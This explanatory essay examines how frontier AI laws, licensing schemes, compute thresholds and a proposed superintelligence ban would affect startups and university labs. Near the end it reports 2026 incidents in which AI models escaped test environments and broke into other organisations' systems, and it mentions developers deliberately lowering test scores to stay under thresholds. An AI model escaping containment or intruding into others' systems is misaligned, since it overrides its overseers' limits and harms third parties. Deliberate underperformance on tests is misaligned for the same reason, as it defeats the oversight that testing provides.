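Licences can become valuable if the government limits their number. Suppose each holder earns $50 million a year more than it would in open competition. A buyer who wanted a 10% return would pay up to $500 million for a permanent licence, and every holder would lose that sum if the government started issuing licences freely. Holders therefore have a strong reason to oppose new licences. For example, New York City capped the number of taxi permits, and by 2014 they were selling for around $1 million each.

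None of the AI laws and bills described so far caps the number of developers, so none creates this sort of value directly. Slow approvals could create it for a while, since a company with an approved model would have the market to itself until the next approval. The FRONTIER Act's licences for verification organisations are a more likely source. If the government licenses only one or two of these organisations at first, they could charge high prices, but their customers would be the very large developers.

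### Losses before the rule applies

A licensing threshold can hurt a startup years before the startup reaches it, because investors pay for what they expect a company to become. Suppose a startup has an even chance of one day training a model that needs a licence, and the licensing office refuses one application in ten. The startup has a 5% chance of being refused, but most of its value probably lies in the futures where it grows large enough to need the licence. If those futures account for nine tenths of its value, and a refusal would wipe that value out, investors should take 9% off the price today. They may take off more if they can't predict what the office will require.

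Reporting and registration don't carry this risk, because nobody can refuse the startup. Investors would deduct only the expected cost of complying, which is much easier to estimate.

Waiting for approval uses up a company's capital even if approval is granted. A startup that has raised $15 million and spends $1 million a month has fifteen months to show results. A 60-day review before release, the longest that the American AI Security Act would allow, would use up about 13% of that money while the startup had nothing new to sell. An established company would wait just as long but could pay its staff from sales of older models. If the review had no deadline, as in the queue that Sacks fears, the startup could not tell its investors how much money it would need.

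### Whether the companies mean to exclude anyone

A large company might support a rule because it wants to exclude rivals, believes the danger is real, already does most of what the rule requires, or hopes that a mild law will prevent a strict one. Its public statements would sound much the same in each case. Transformer took the endorsements of SB 315 as a sign that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't expect compliance to be onerous. If they are right, the law isn't much of a barrier to anyone else either.

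The specific rules a company asks for are better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation. A company that wanted to keep small rivals out would ask for low thresholds, no exemptions and demanding approvals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to Sacks in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds protecting startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". Amodei made the same defence in August 2026, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed to the exemptions for companies with little revenue or low training costs. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, reports the exchange and thinks licensing need not lead to regulatory capture.

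The exemptions make it hard to believe that Anthropic is trying to exclude startups with $10 million, but they are weaker evidence that it isn't trying to exclude its closest competitors. Anthropic's June framework covers heavily funded labs even if they have no sales, and such a lab is much more likely than a small startup to take Anthropic's customers. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes Sacks telling Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 to stop pretending that they needed evaluators to police "competitors who aren't even at the frontier", an objection that the exemptions don't answer.

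Both companies have also sought weaker rules, which doesn't fit well with the theory that they want high barriers. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. It didn't support SB 53 either, and said only after the bill had passed that it could "live with it". Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft federal bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for the outside evaluators, and a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm to its developer. The government could act only against three kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on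 lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Hashim thinks the draft puts Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety, but that is a different kind of self-interest from the one Sacks alleges. A company trying to keep competitors out of its market would want evaluations to be expensive and approvals hard to get, whereas this draft makes evaluations cheap and lets a model stay on sale unless a judge stops it.

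Another possible motive is distrust of the executive branch. In comments that appear in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock suggests that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit these powers for that reason. Anthropic has reason for distrust, since the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make it suspend access to its newest models (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has said that the draft doesn't include everything the company would like to see in law. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to revise the part that overrides state laws.

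In his November essay, Amodei asks for much more than the draft does, and he opposes any broad override of state laws. Sacks took the difference as proof of bad faith and asked whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists were doing. The company might equally have changed its mind after a month of criticism.

Others point to the timing. Amodei published his essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the shares rose about 7% on the morning the news spread, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. It also notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. OhmyNews connects the essay with the release of Google's Gemini 4, which some reviewers rated above Claude. But Amodei has been asking Congress for rules since 2023, so almost any essay of his would have followed some commercial event.

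Critics who make this argument have interests as well. A lobbying network backed by a16z opposed SB 315, whose heavier duties apply only to the largest developers, so a wish to spare startups can't fully explain the opposition. Opposition from a16z is no more proof that a law harms small companies than support from Anthropic is.

### Whether the rules exclude anyone

A rule can protect large companies even if nobody intended it to. In the United States, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on principle, while bootleggers supported them for profit, and the economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* applies the phrase to AI and concedes that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, rejects the charge of capture, arguing that big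 business created these regulations and so has no need to capture them. The effect on competitors depends on what the rule costs and whom it covers, and one can examine both without settling anyone's motives.

A compute threshold limits the share of a developer's budget that compliance can take (F/B), because crossing the threshold requires a large budget. Renting the chips for 10^26 FLOP cost about $190 million in October 2026. A $2 million compliance cost is about 1% of that, and a smaller share of the developer's whole budget. Compliance would have to cost $38 million a year to reach 20% of the rent. At 10^25 FLOP the rent is about $19 million, so the same $2 million is more than a tenth of it. The developer in the critics' example, who has $10 million and pays 20% of it, would have to be under a rule that has a much lower threshold, has no threshold, or counts training done by someone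 else.

Sacks's warning about fine-tuning concerns a rule of that last type. If Anthropic's bill keeps the size tests in the June framework, nearly every startup that adapts an open-weight model would be too small for the bill to cover. If the bill relies on compute alone and counts the original training, Sacks's concern is justified.

The effect of licensing on competition also depends on how much competition exists now. Sacks himself says that Anthropic and OpenAI already have a duopoly at the frontier, and they acquired it without licensing. Amodei attributes the concentration to the cost of computing. In June he proposed the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs, as a model for AI, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Two companies make most of the world's large airliners, but it is hard to tell how much of that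 is due to certification and how much to the enormous cost of designing an airliner. If AI licensing is introduced now and the market stays concentrated, it will likewise be hard to tell how much licensing contributed.

The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would probably put the leading companies at a disadvantage. It would apply to new models that are much more capable than existing ones, which companies that are catching up rarely have. Amodei called his own company's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are seldom more than a few months apart. A follower could use three months to close much of that gap. The American Conservative sees this as a cartel, since companies that all agree to slow down can all spend less. That would help their finances, and customers might wait longer for better models, but it would not in itself keep startups out.

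Exempt developers may have most to lose if licensing reduces the supply of open-weight models. Townhall names Meta, which gives its models away, as the competitor most exposed to an approval process, and puts open models about four months behind the best closed ones. Meta can afford any compliance cost mentioned here, but it can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. If the law held Meta responsible for what people did with the model, it might stop publishing the weights. Startups and university groups that build on those models would then have to rent access from a closed company or start from an older model, even though the law exempted them.

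## The view that compute thresholds leave smaller developers alone

Many defenders of compute thresholds share the critics' fear that regulation will entrench the largest companies, but they think a threshold is what prevents it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece from late 2024, argues that AI regulation without one would punish startups and make only a marginal difference to safety. The fullest versions of the case come from Heim and Koessler and from *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI. (Lennart Heim is an author of both, so they aren't quite independent opinions.)

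### Why the duties should fall on the rich

The argument begins with the claim that dangerous new abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, should appear first in models trained with an unusually large amount of compute. Researchers have found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls predictably as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models with lower loss also tend to be better at practical tasks.

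Transformer adds that leading models have tended to arrive in waves. GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 took similar amounts of compute and had roughly equal abilities. Regulators could set a threshold just above the current wave and test any model that crosses it. If the tests found nothing dangerous, regulators could raise the threshold before the next wave.

Developers can estimate compute in advance, so a duty to protect the model's weights can apply from the first day of training. A compute threshold also discourages evasion, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below it, without improving its methods, gets a worse model. Heim and Koessler contrast this with a threshold based on a test score, where a developer might lower the score on purpose without making the model much less useful.

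Only rich organisations can pay for that much compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. Those figures are low, because Heim and Koessler assumed an H100 rent of $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic, and the figures imply chips working at over 70% of their rated speed. But even at $70 million, a developer that can pay for the run can presumably also pay for some lawyers and safety staff, and developers that can't pay for it have no duties to meet.

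California's legislators made the same reasoning explicit in 2024 when they added a threshold of $100 million in computing costs to SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi called it "Obvious Nonsense" for any company that spent that much to claim to be the "little guy".

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make a similar claim. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin says the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and spares startups because coverage depends on large investments in AI research. Coverage does depend on such investments in the bill's two upper tiers, but the lowest tier has no spending test. "Handful" fits the five companies that Second Thoughts counts, but Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect thresholds to cover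 many more models by 2028.

The exemption would also be limited to duties that concern large-scale dangers. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on compute. A two-person company whose software screens job applicants would still have to obey the law on discrimination, privacy and copyright.

### What a rule without a threshold would cost

Critics of compute thresholds often say that regulators should look at what a model can do. Transformer agrees that decisions about releasing a model should rest on tests of its abilities, but points out that without a threshold someone would have to test every new model, which would be a "death knell for many startups". It prefers a two-stage system in which compute determines which models are tested for dangerous abilities, and the results determine whether the government restricts them.

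Assuming a serious round of tests costs $500,000 per model, testing would equal about 0.3% of the cost of renting the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run. The university group in the earlier example spent about $190,000 on its 10^23 FLOP run, so the tests would cost more than two and a half times as much as the training.

This is a good argument for having some threshold, but a weaker one for basing it on compute. A revenue threshold, which Andreessen Horowitz prefers, would spare startups too. Transformer objects that the usual alternatives to compute are even worse indicators of a model's abilities, and that many of them, such as the number of users, are known only after release. The second objection doesn't apply to revenue, since a company knows last year's revenue before it starts training. But a revenue threshold would exempt a lab with billions of dollars from investors and no customers,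 and such a lab could well build the most dangerous model of its time.

California may soon test the warning. In November, state officials recommended that California set baseline standards for "all AI companies" and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Legislators could still limit these recommendations to large developers. If they took "all" literally, a university spin-off selling one small model would need outside testers, as OpenAI would. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, also treats the question of which companies to cover as undecided.

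### Compliance as a share of a training run

Few figures have been published on what the frontier AI laws cost developers, so checking the claim that covered developers can afford the duties means estimating the cost from assumptions. One assumption is that a safety specialist or compliance lawyer costs $400,000 a year, including overheads. A developer with only the lighter duties, mainly model reports and incident reports, might need two such people and $200,000 of outside legal advice. A developer with the full duties might need ten such people and $3 million for outside testing, auditing and lawyers.

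| Duties | Assumed yearly cost | Share of the rent for 10^26 FLOP ($190 million) | Share of the rent for 10^25 FLOP ($19 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | $1 million | 0.5% | 5% |
| Full | $7 million | 4% | 37% |

The cost of full duties is small compared with the thresholds in the American laws. In California, full duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue, and a yearly cost of $7 million would be 1.4% of that. A company that only just reached the FRONTIER Act's middle tier would have spent $1 billion on AI in three years, and three years of full duties would add about 2%. The true shares may be lower, because large blocks of chips cost more than the market rate. Dwarkesh calculates in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that Google is paying SpaceX roughly twice the going hourly price for 110,000 chips.

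The European threshold looks much worse. A startup that has just crossed it must meet the full duties, which on these assumptions cost more than a third of what it spends renting chips for the run. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, they would cost as much as the run. If the startup's whole budget is five times the chip rent, the duties cost about 7% of that budget, which is bearable but not negligible.

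Anthropic's staffing gives a rough upper figure for the cost of compliance. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Assuming 150 people in total at $1 million each, the teams would cost $150 million a year. That would add about 2% to the $7.33 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Inc. Russia, citing Reuters' account of a draft prospectus. For a startup that had rented chips for a single 10^26 run, the same teams would cost nearly 80% of the rent. Much of this work probably goes beyond what any current law requires. But if regulators came to expect every covered developer to match the leading companies, startups just above the threshold would struggle to pay for the staff.

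The shares also depend on how regulators count cost and compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) agrees that cost and compute thresholds can spare smaller developers, but says they are useful only with sound accounting rules. A startup near a threshold can't budget for compliance if it doesn't know whether its failed runs and synthetic data count toward it.

### Hooker's objection

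In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that compute thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler think her paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for, but they concede much of it. Compute correlates with loss, loss with abilities and abilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, and the errors can build up. If each correlation were 0.8 and the errors at each step were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

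Developers can also get more ability from the same compute. The law firm Cravath (2026) gives the example of distillation, in which a developer gets powerful abilities with a fraction of the FLOP by training a model on another model's outputs. Pistillo and colleagues cite research showing that improvements made after training can help a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. They also warn that small specialised models, such as those for designing drugs, could help someone design a pathogen.

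The standard reply is that compute should serve only as a first filter. Heim and Koessler compare it with the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, in which officials first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and do a full assessment only if it does. They add that a crude measure should trigger only fairly light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and that a developer should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary.

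That answer is satisfactory for large models that turn out to be harmless, since their developers only have to pay for the tests and take some temporary precautions. It doesn't help with a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody is required to test it.

New evidence suggests that this gap is already wide at 10^26 FLOP. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less compute than that. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic didn't get below the line by leaving out part of the training. A reply to the post points out that the largest models may still have used more, since Kaplan says only "most". Kaplan also explains that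 the loss predicted by scaling laws measures only pre-training. Reinforcement learning then teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, so its abilities can grow while that loss stays the same.

So it is no longer safe to assume that dangerous abilities will appear first above 10^26 FLOP. But it is still reasonable to expect them first at very rich companies, since Anthropic spent billions of dollars on computing even though many of its models fell below that threshold. Defenders of an exemption for small developers might therefore do better to rely on a company's total AI spending, as the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act partly do, than on the compute used for one model.

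Another remedy is to add a capability test for models below the threshold. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Transformer suggests a similar clause but calls it "a bit of a fudge". Such a clause would also make the exemption less certain. If a startup distilled an excellent model for $1 million, the Commission could give it the same duties as the much richer developers the threshold was meant to catch.

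### What smaller developers might gain

Some supporters go further and say that smaller developers benefit from rules that apply only to large ones. They might, for example, get free information. Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents SB 53 as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies, and Anthropic has since published the safety framework that the law requires. A startup could copy the framework's methods instead of inventing its own, and a university group could check whether the company's tests are any good.

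It seems plausible that small developers benefit from what large ones publish under SB 53, but this was not the law's main purpose. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe it as a way to produce evidence for policymakers. The law has been in force for less than a year, so there has been little time to find out whether small developers use the published information. The EU's rules benefit startups more directly, because they require model developers to give companies building on their models documentation that a startup needs for its own product.

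Rules might also make customers more willing to trust AI from an unfamiliar company. California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the laws don't require developers to have an audit, but an audit can reduce a developer's legal liability for harm. A startup selling to hospitals could buy an audit and show it to them. However, a large company can buy one more easily, and if hospitals began to insist on audits, the startup would have to buy one to sell to them, even though the law doesn't require one. Auditors don't have to register until 2029, so any effect on sales is still a guess.

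The last claimed benefit is that the rules restrain the largest companies. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that mandatory disclosure would create a "level playing field", because labs would otherwise be tempted to cut back their safety work to compete. Anthropic is an interested party, and the rivals it had in mind were other developers of powerful models. A startup would benefit only if the rules slowed the large companies down or raised their prices. Costs of 1% or 2% are unlikely to do either, so if compliance is as cheap for large companies as the defenders of thresholds say, it won't give smaller competitors much of an advantage.

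## The view that wide restriction is worth its cost to small labs

Exempting small developers is safe only while they can't build anything catastrophic. Some people doubt this will last and want limits that also cover developers much smaller than the leading companies. They accept that startups and university groups would have to give up some work that poses no danger today. Their main worry is superintelligence, AI that is much more capable than people at every mental task. They think it could cause human extinction no matter who builds it, so they don't think a developer's revenue should matter.

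The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026.

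### The draft agreement

The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the American one. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. It would have to show them its code and data, and could use only training methods on an approved list. This is a licence in the strict sense, which neither the EU nor any of the three American states requires.

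| Training run | Rule under the agreement | Chip rent at the October 2026 price |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to $19,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval beforehand, then monitoring | $19,000 to $1.9 million |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Above $1.9 million |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | Above $190,000 |

Only one of the four imagined developers, the university group, could train its model again, and it would need the inspectors' approval. The startup with $5 million in sales used 20 times the maximum compute allowed. The coalition could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology and safety evaluations.

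People who adapt open models would keep more of their freedom. The limits count only the modifier's own computing, so the $800 fine-tuning run described earlier would use about 4% of the computing allowed without approval. But modifiers would have no new large models to adapt, only existing ones. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 of these above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025.

The draft also limits hardware. Anyone whose connected chips had more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to declare them and keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. The rule might still cover a small lab, because a single server with eight of Nvidia's faster B200s would exceed the limit. Owners of small clusters would still own their chips but would usually have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely.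 The main text gives governments 120 days to register every cluster, while an appendix allows up to two years for the smallest ones.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to match the training limits. They calculate that a cluster of that size, using fast low-precision arithmetic, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone with undeclared chips could therefore train a small model without approval but would probably give up on training one large enough to be banned.

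The third set of limits would apply to research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Governments would monitor some of this work and prohibit the rest, and they would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

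### Why a fixed limit would not hold

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it with an argument about thresholds. Suppose some dangerous ability takes just over 10^24 FLOP of training today, and governments ban runs of that size. Researchers go on improving their algorithms, so a year later the same ability takes less compute and a developer can reach it lawfully. To keep the ability out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit as fast as the algorithms improve. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, then after t years the limit must be:

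10^24 / 3^t FLOP

The compute threshold would fall to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. A developer could then break the law with a training run that costs $19,000 at October's rental prices. The chip limit would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible.

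Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. After another jump like that, the limit could be far too high before officials noticed. An approach other than deep learning might need much less compute still.

Anyone who wants the limit to last must therefore either keep lowering it until it covers nearly everyone, or slow the research that makes it obsolete. The draft mostly slows the research. A university group could still train small models without permission, but it couldn't look for much better ways to train them, which is the only reason some groups train small models.

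A defender of exemptions could argue that the richest companies will reach any dangerous ability first, so governments can leave small labs alone and use the time to prepare defences. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would always be ready, and mention biological weapons as a case where attacking may stay cheaper than defending. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The same reasoning applies to small labs, because once the leading companies stop, the danger comes from whoever is next, and an exemption would draw the leaders' former staff and investors to the exempt labs.

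Limits on small labs make sense as part of a general halt, but much less sense if a government adopts them alone. While the largest companies are still racing to build superintelligence, a rule that stops a university group from training a model at 10^23 FLOP does very little to prevent it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently. Their release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or is able to destroy or disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from early September, had used a broader definition that included systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording,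 a model's legality could depend on how a stranger might modify it, which would be a serious problem for anyone who publishes weights.

The bill would also pause the development of "advanced AI" until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and then replace the pause with a licensing system. Companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute the models the bill covers and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

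The number of small developers the pause would stop depends on what counts as "advanced". Neither of the sponsors' two summaries includes a compute threshold, a revenue test or an exemption for research. If "advanced" meant only the most capable models of the day, the pause would barely affect most university groups.

The bill's list of forbidden traits could affect many more people. In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Del Schlangen explains that the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking. Because the ban covers possession, it could apply to someone who has only downloaded an open-weight model.

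Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. Prison terms could apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and to people unaffiliated with any company. An independent researcher who wasn't sure whether a model had a forbidden trait, and didn't have a large company's lawyers to ask, would have good reason to delete it.

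The bill is still in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That bill would probably affect far fewer small developers.

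### Whether the largest companies would lose most

Supporters present these measures as restraints on the powerful. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes the bill's purpose as stopping "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people can't control. Scher and colleagues expect that without a halt, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, if anyone can control it at all.

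The largest companies would surely lose the most money. They are investing hundreds of billions of dollars because they expect better models, and a halt would make much of that investment worthless. They also own most of the chips. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and clusters of fewer than 100 last. A university group that had to send its code to inspectors would lose some time and privacy, but it could still publish a model trained with 10^23 FLOP if the inspectors approved.

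The draft agreement would let the leading companies keep selling their existing models, some of which took hundreds of times more compute than anyone could lawfully use again. A startup could not train a competitor. It could add up to 10^23 FLOP of training to an old open-weight model, but its product would probably remain behind. The agreement would end the leaders' growth, but it would also protect them from new rivals for as long as the halt lasted, which could be decades. Critics who worry about regulatory capture would have a stronger case against this agreement than against any of the state laws.

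Sanders and Casar's bill would restrict the leading labs more. If their current models have a forbidden trait, the labs would have to stop offering those models and stop training new ones.

### Ordinary models and the people who study them

In *Reason*, Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The bill's sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the bill's list. He thinks it is wrong to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done.

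The sponsors would probably not see this as a mistake. Casar said in the release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous abilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he also said on a press call that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. The sponsors also point to incidents in 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. These incidents answer Schlangen's point about harm, at least for those companies, but they don't explain why a student with a downloaded model should face the same maximum sentence as an executive of the company that trained it.

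Scher and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by limiting training while leaving people free to run existing models. In 2025, when they wrote, they thought no model could contribute much to building superintelligence. They said that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well. The evaluation group METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI now helps with the research. So a version of the agreement written today would probably need to limit running the strongest models, and it would then also cover startups and researchers who only use AI.

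Independent safety research is a harder case, because a halt is meant to give that research time. Under the draft, ending the halt depends partly on a strong record of solving alignment problems, meaning problems in making AI do what people intend. Researchers could still test existing models and study their internals, and the coalition could exempt safety evaluations from the training limits. But the line between making a model safer and making it better is often unclear. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, grew partly out of safety research and made chatbots far more useful. A group with a similar idea would have to ask officials for permission, and a cautious official might well refuse. Anyone who studies dangerous abilities needs a model that has them, so under the American bill, a possession ban without a research exemption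 would stop that work altogether.

A halt would probably reduce the number of independent researchers and give those who remained more time. Whether that is a good trade depends on how close superintelligence is. If it is three years away, a larger field with only those three years may achieve less than a smaller field with twenty. The restrictions would do a lot of harm for little benefit if it is forty years away.

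### Inspectors at universities, and the people who appoint them

Enforcement would reach universities. Scher and colleagues note that governments could easily obtain records of academic chip purchases, and they expect investigators to turn to startups and research organisations within about 100 days. To check compliance with the research limits, officials might interview scientists, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Doctoral students would be especially exposed because they need to publish, and a ban on publishing could end a thesis.

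Scher and colleagues reply that few people would need watching. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and suggest that only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and any of them could find a method that cuts training costs. Scher and colleagues also cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Paying AI researchers to change fields would reduce the harm to them, though the draft doesn't guarantee such payments. In the United States, a ban on publishing would also raise a constitutional question that the courts have never settled, even for nuclear secrets.

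The last objection is that whoever grants permission gains a great deal of power. American and Chinese inspectors could each block any training run above 10^22 FLOP, so a Brazilian startup planning a $20,000 run would need the consent of two foreign governments. The head of the coalition's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately, for 30 days, if waiting posed a security risk. Under the draft, a developer whose application failed could not appeal directly, because only governments can bring disputes. It would have to persuade its government to take up the case, which a national champion could do more easily than a university group.

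Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow authority, openness and shared control as safeguards. They consider a race to superintelligence a much greater danger to freedom, because the winner could gain unrivalled economic and military power. That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near and someone can control it. Either way, a small lab whose work turns out to be harmless would lose out if inspectors vetoed it. The draft offers compensation for the lab's chips but not for the research it had to abandon.

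## Whether a fixed threshold comes to cover smaller developers over time

Defenders of compute thresholds expect most small developers to stay far below them, while critics expect ordinary startups to cross them as computing gets cheaper. Better training methods complicate both predictions, because a threshold may exclude some of the strongest models while covering weaker ones.

### Forecasts of the number of models

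In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two of them with more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. They give each range a 90% chance of containing the true number. They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year.

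Kumar and Manning forecast all the computing that developers would use for AI, then divided it by use and by model size. In a database of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI, total training compute grew 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023. The forecast in another analysis was only 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning gave the slower figure three times as much weight, which gave a rate of about 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of the computing would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and to running finished models. They then split the training share among large and small models in the historical proportions. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models that used at least a tenth as much as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra.

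For smaller developers, the most important assumption is the share of a year's training compute that the largest run uses. If it uses half, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it uses a twentieth, up to 20 can. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to enter the field, and name xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. That seems optimistic, since Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024.

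Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead, and projects the size of that run from investment, chip prices and the length of the run. Its median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If investment levels off, the projection falls to about 10 models in 2027 and 61 in 2030. If investment booms, it rises to about 80 and 528. Epoch AI counts a base model and all its later refinements as one model, so a law that treats each refined version separately would cover more models.

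The two forecasts use the same database, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. The database also leaves out obscure models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, but only 156 were notable enough to include. Smaller developers' models are the most likely to be missing, which matters most for the lower European threshold.

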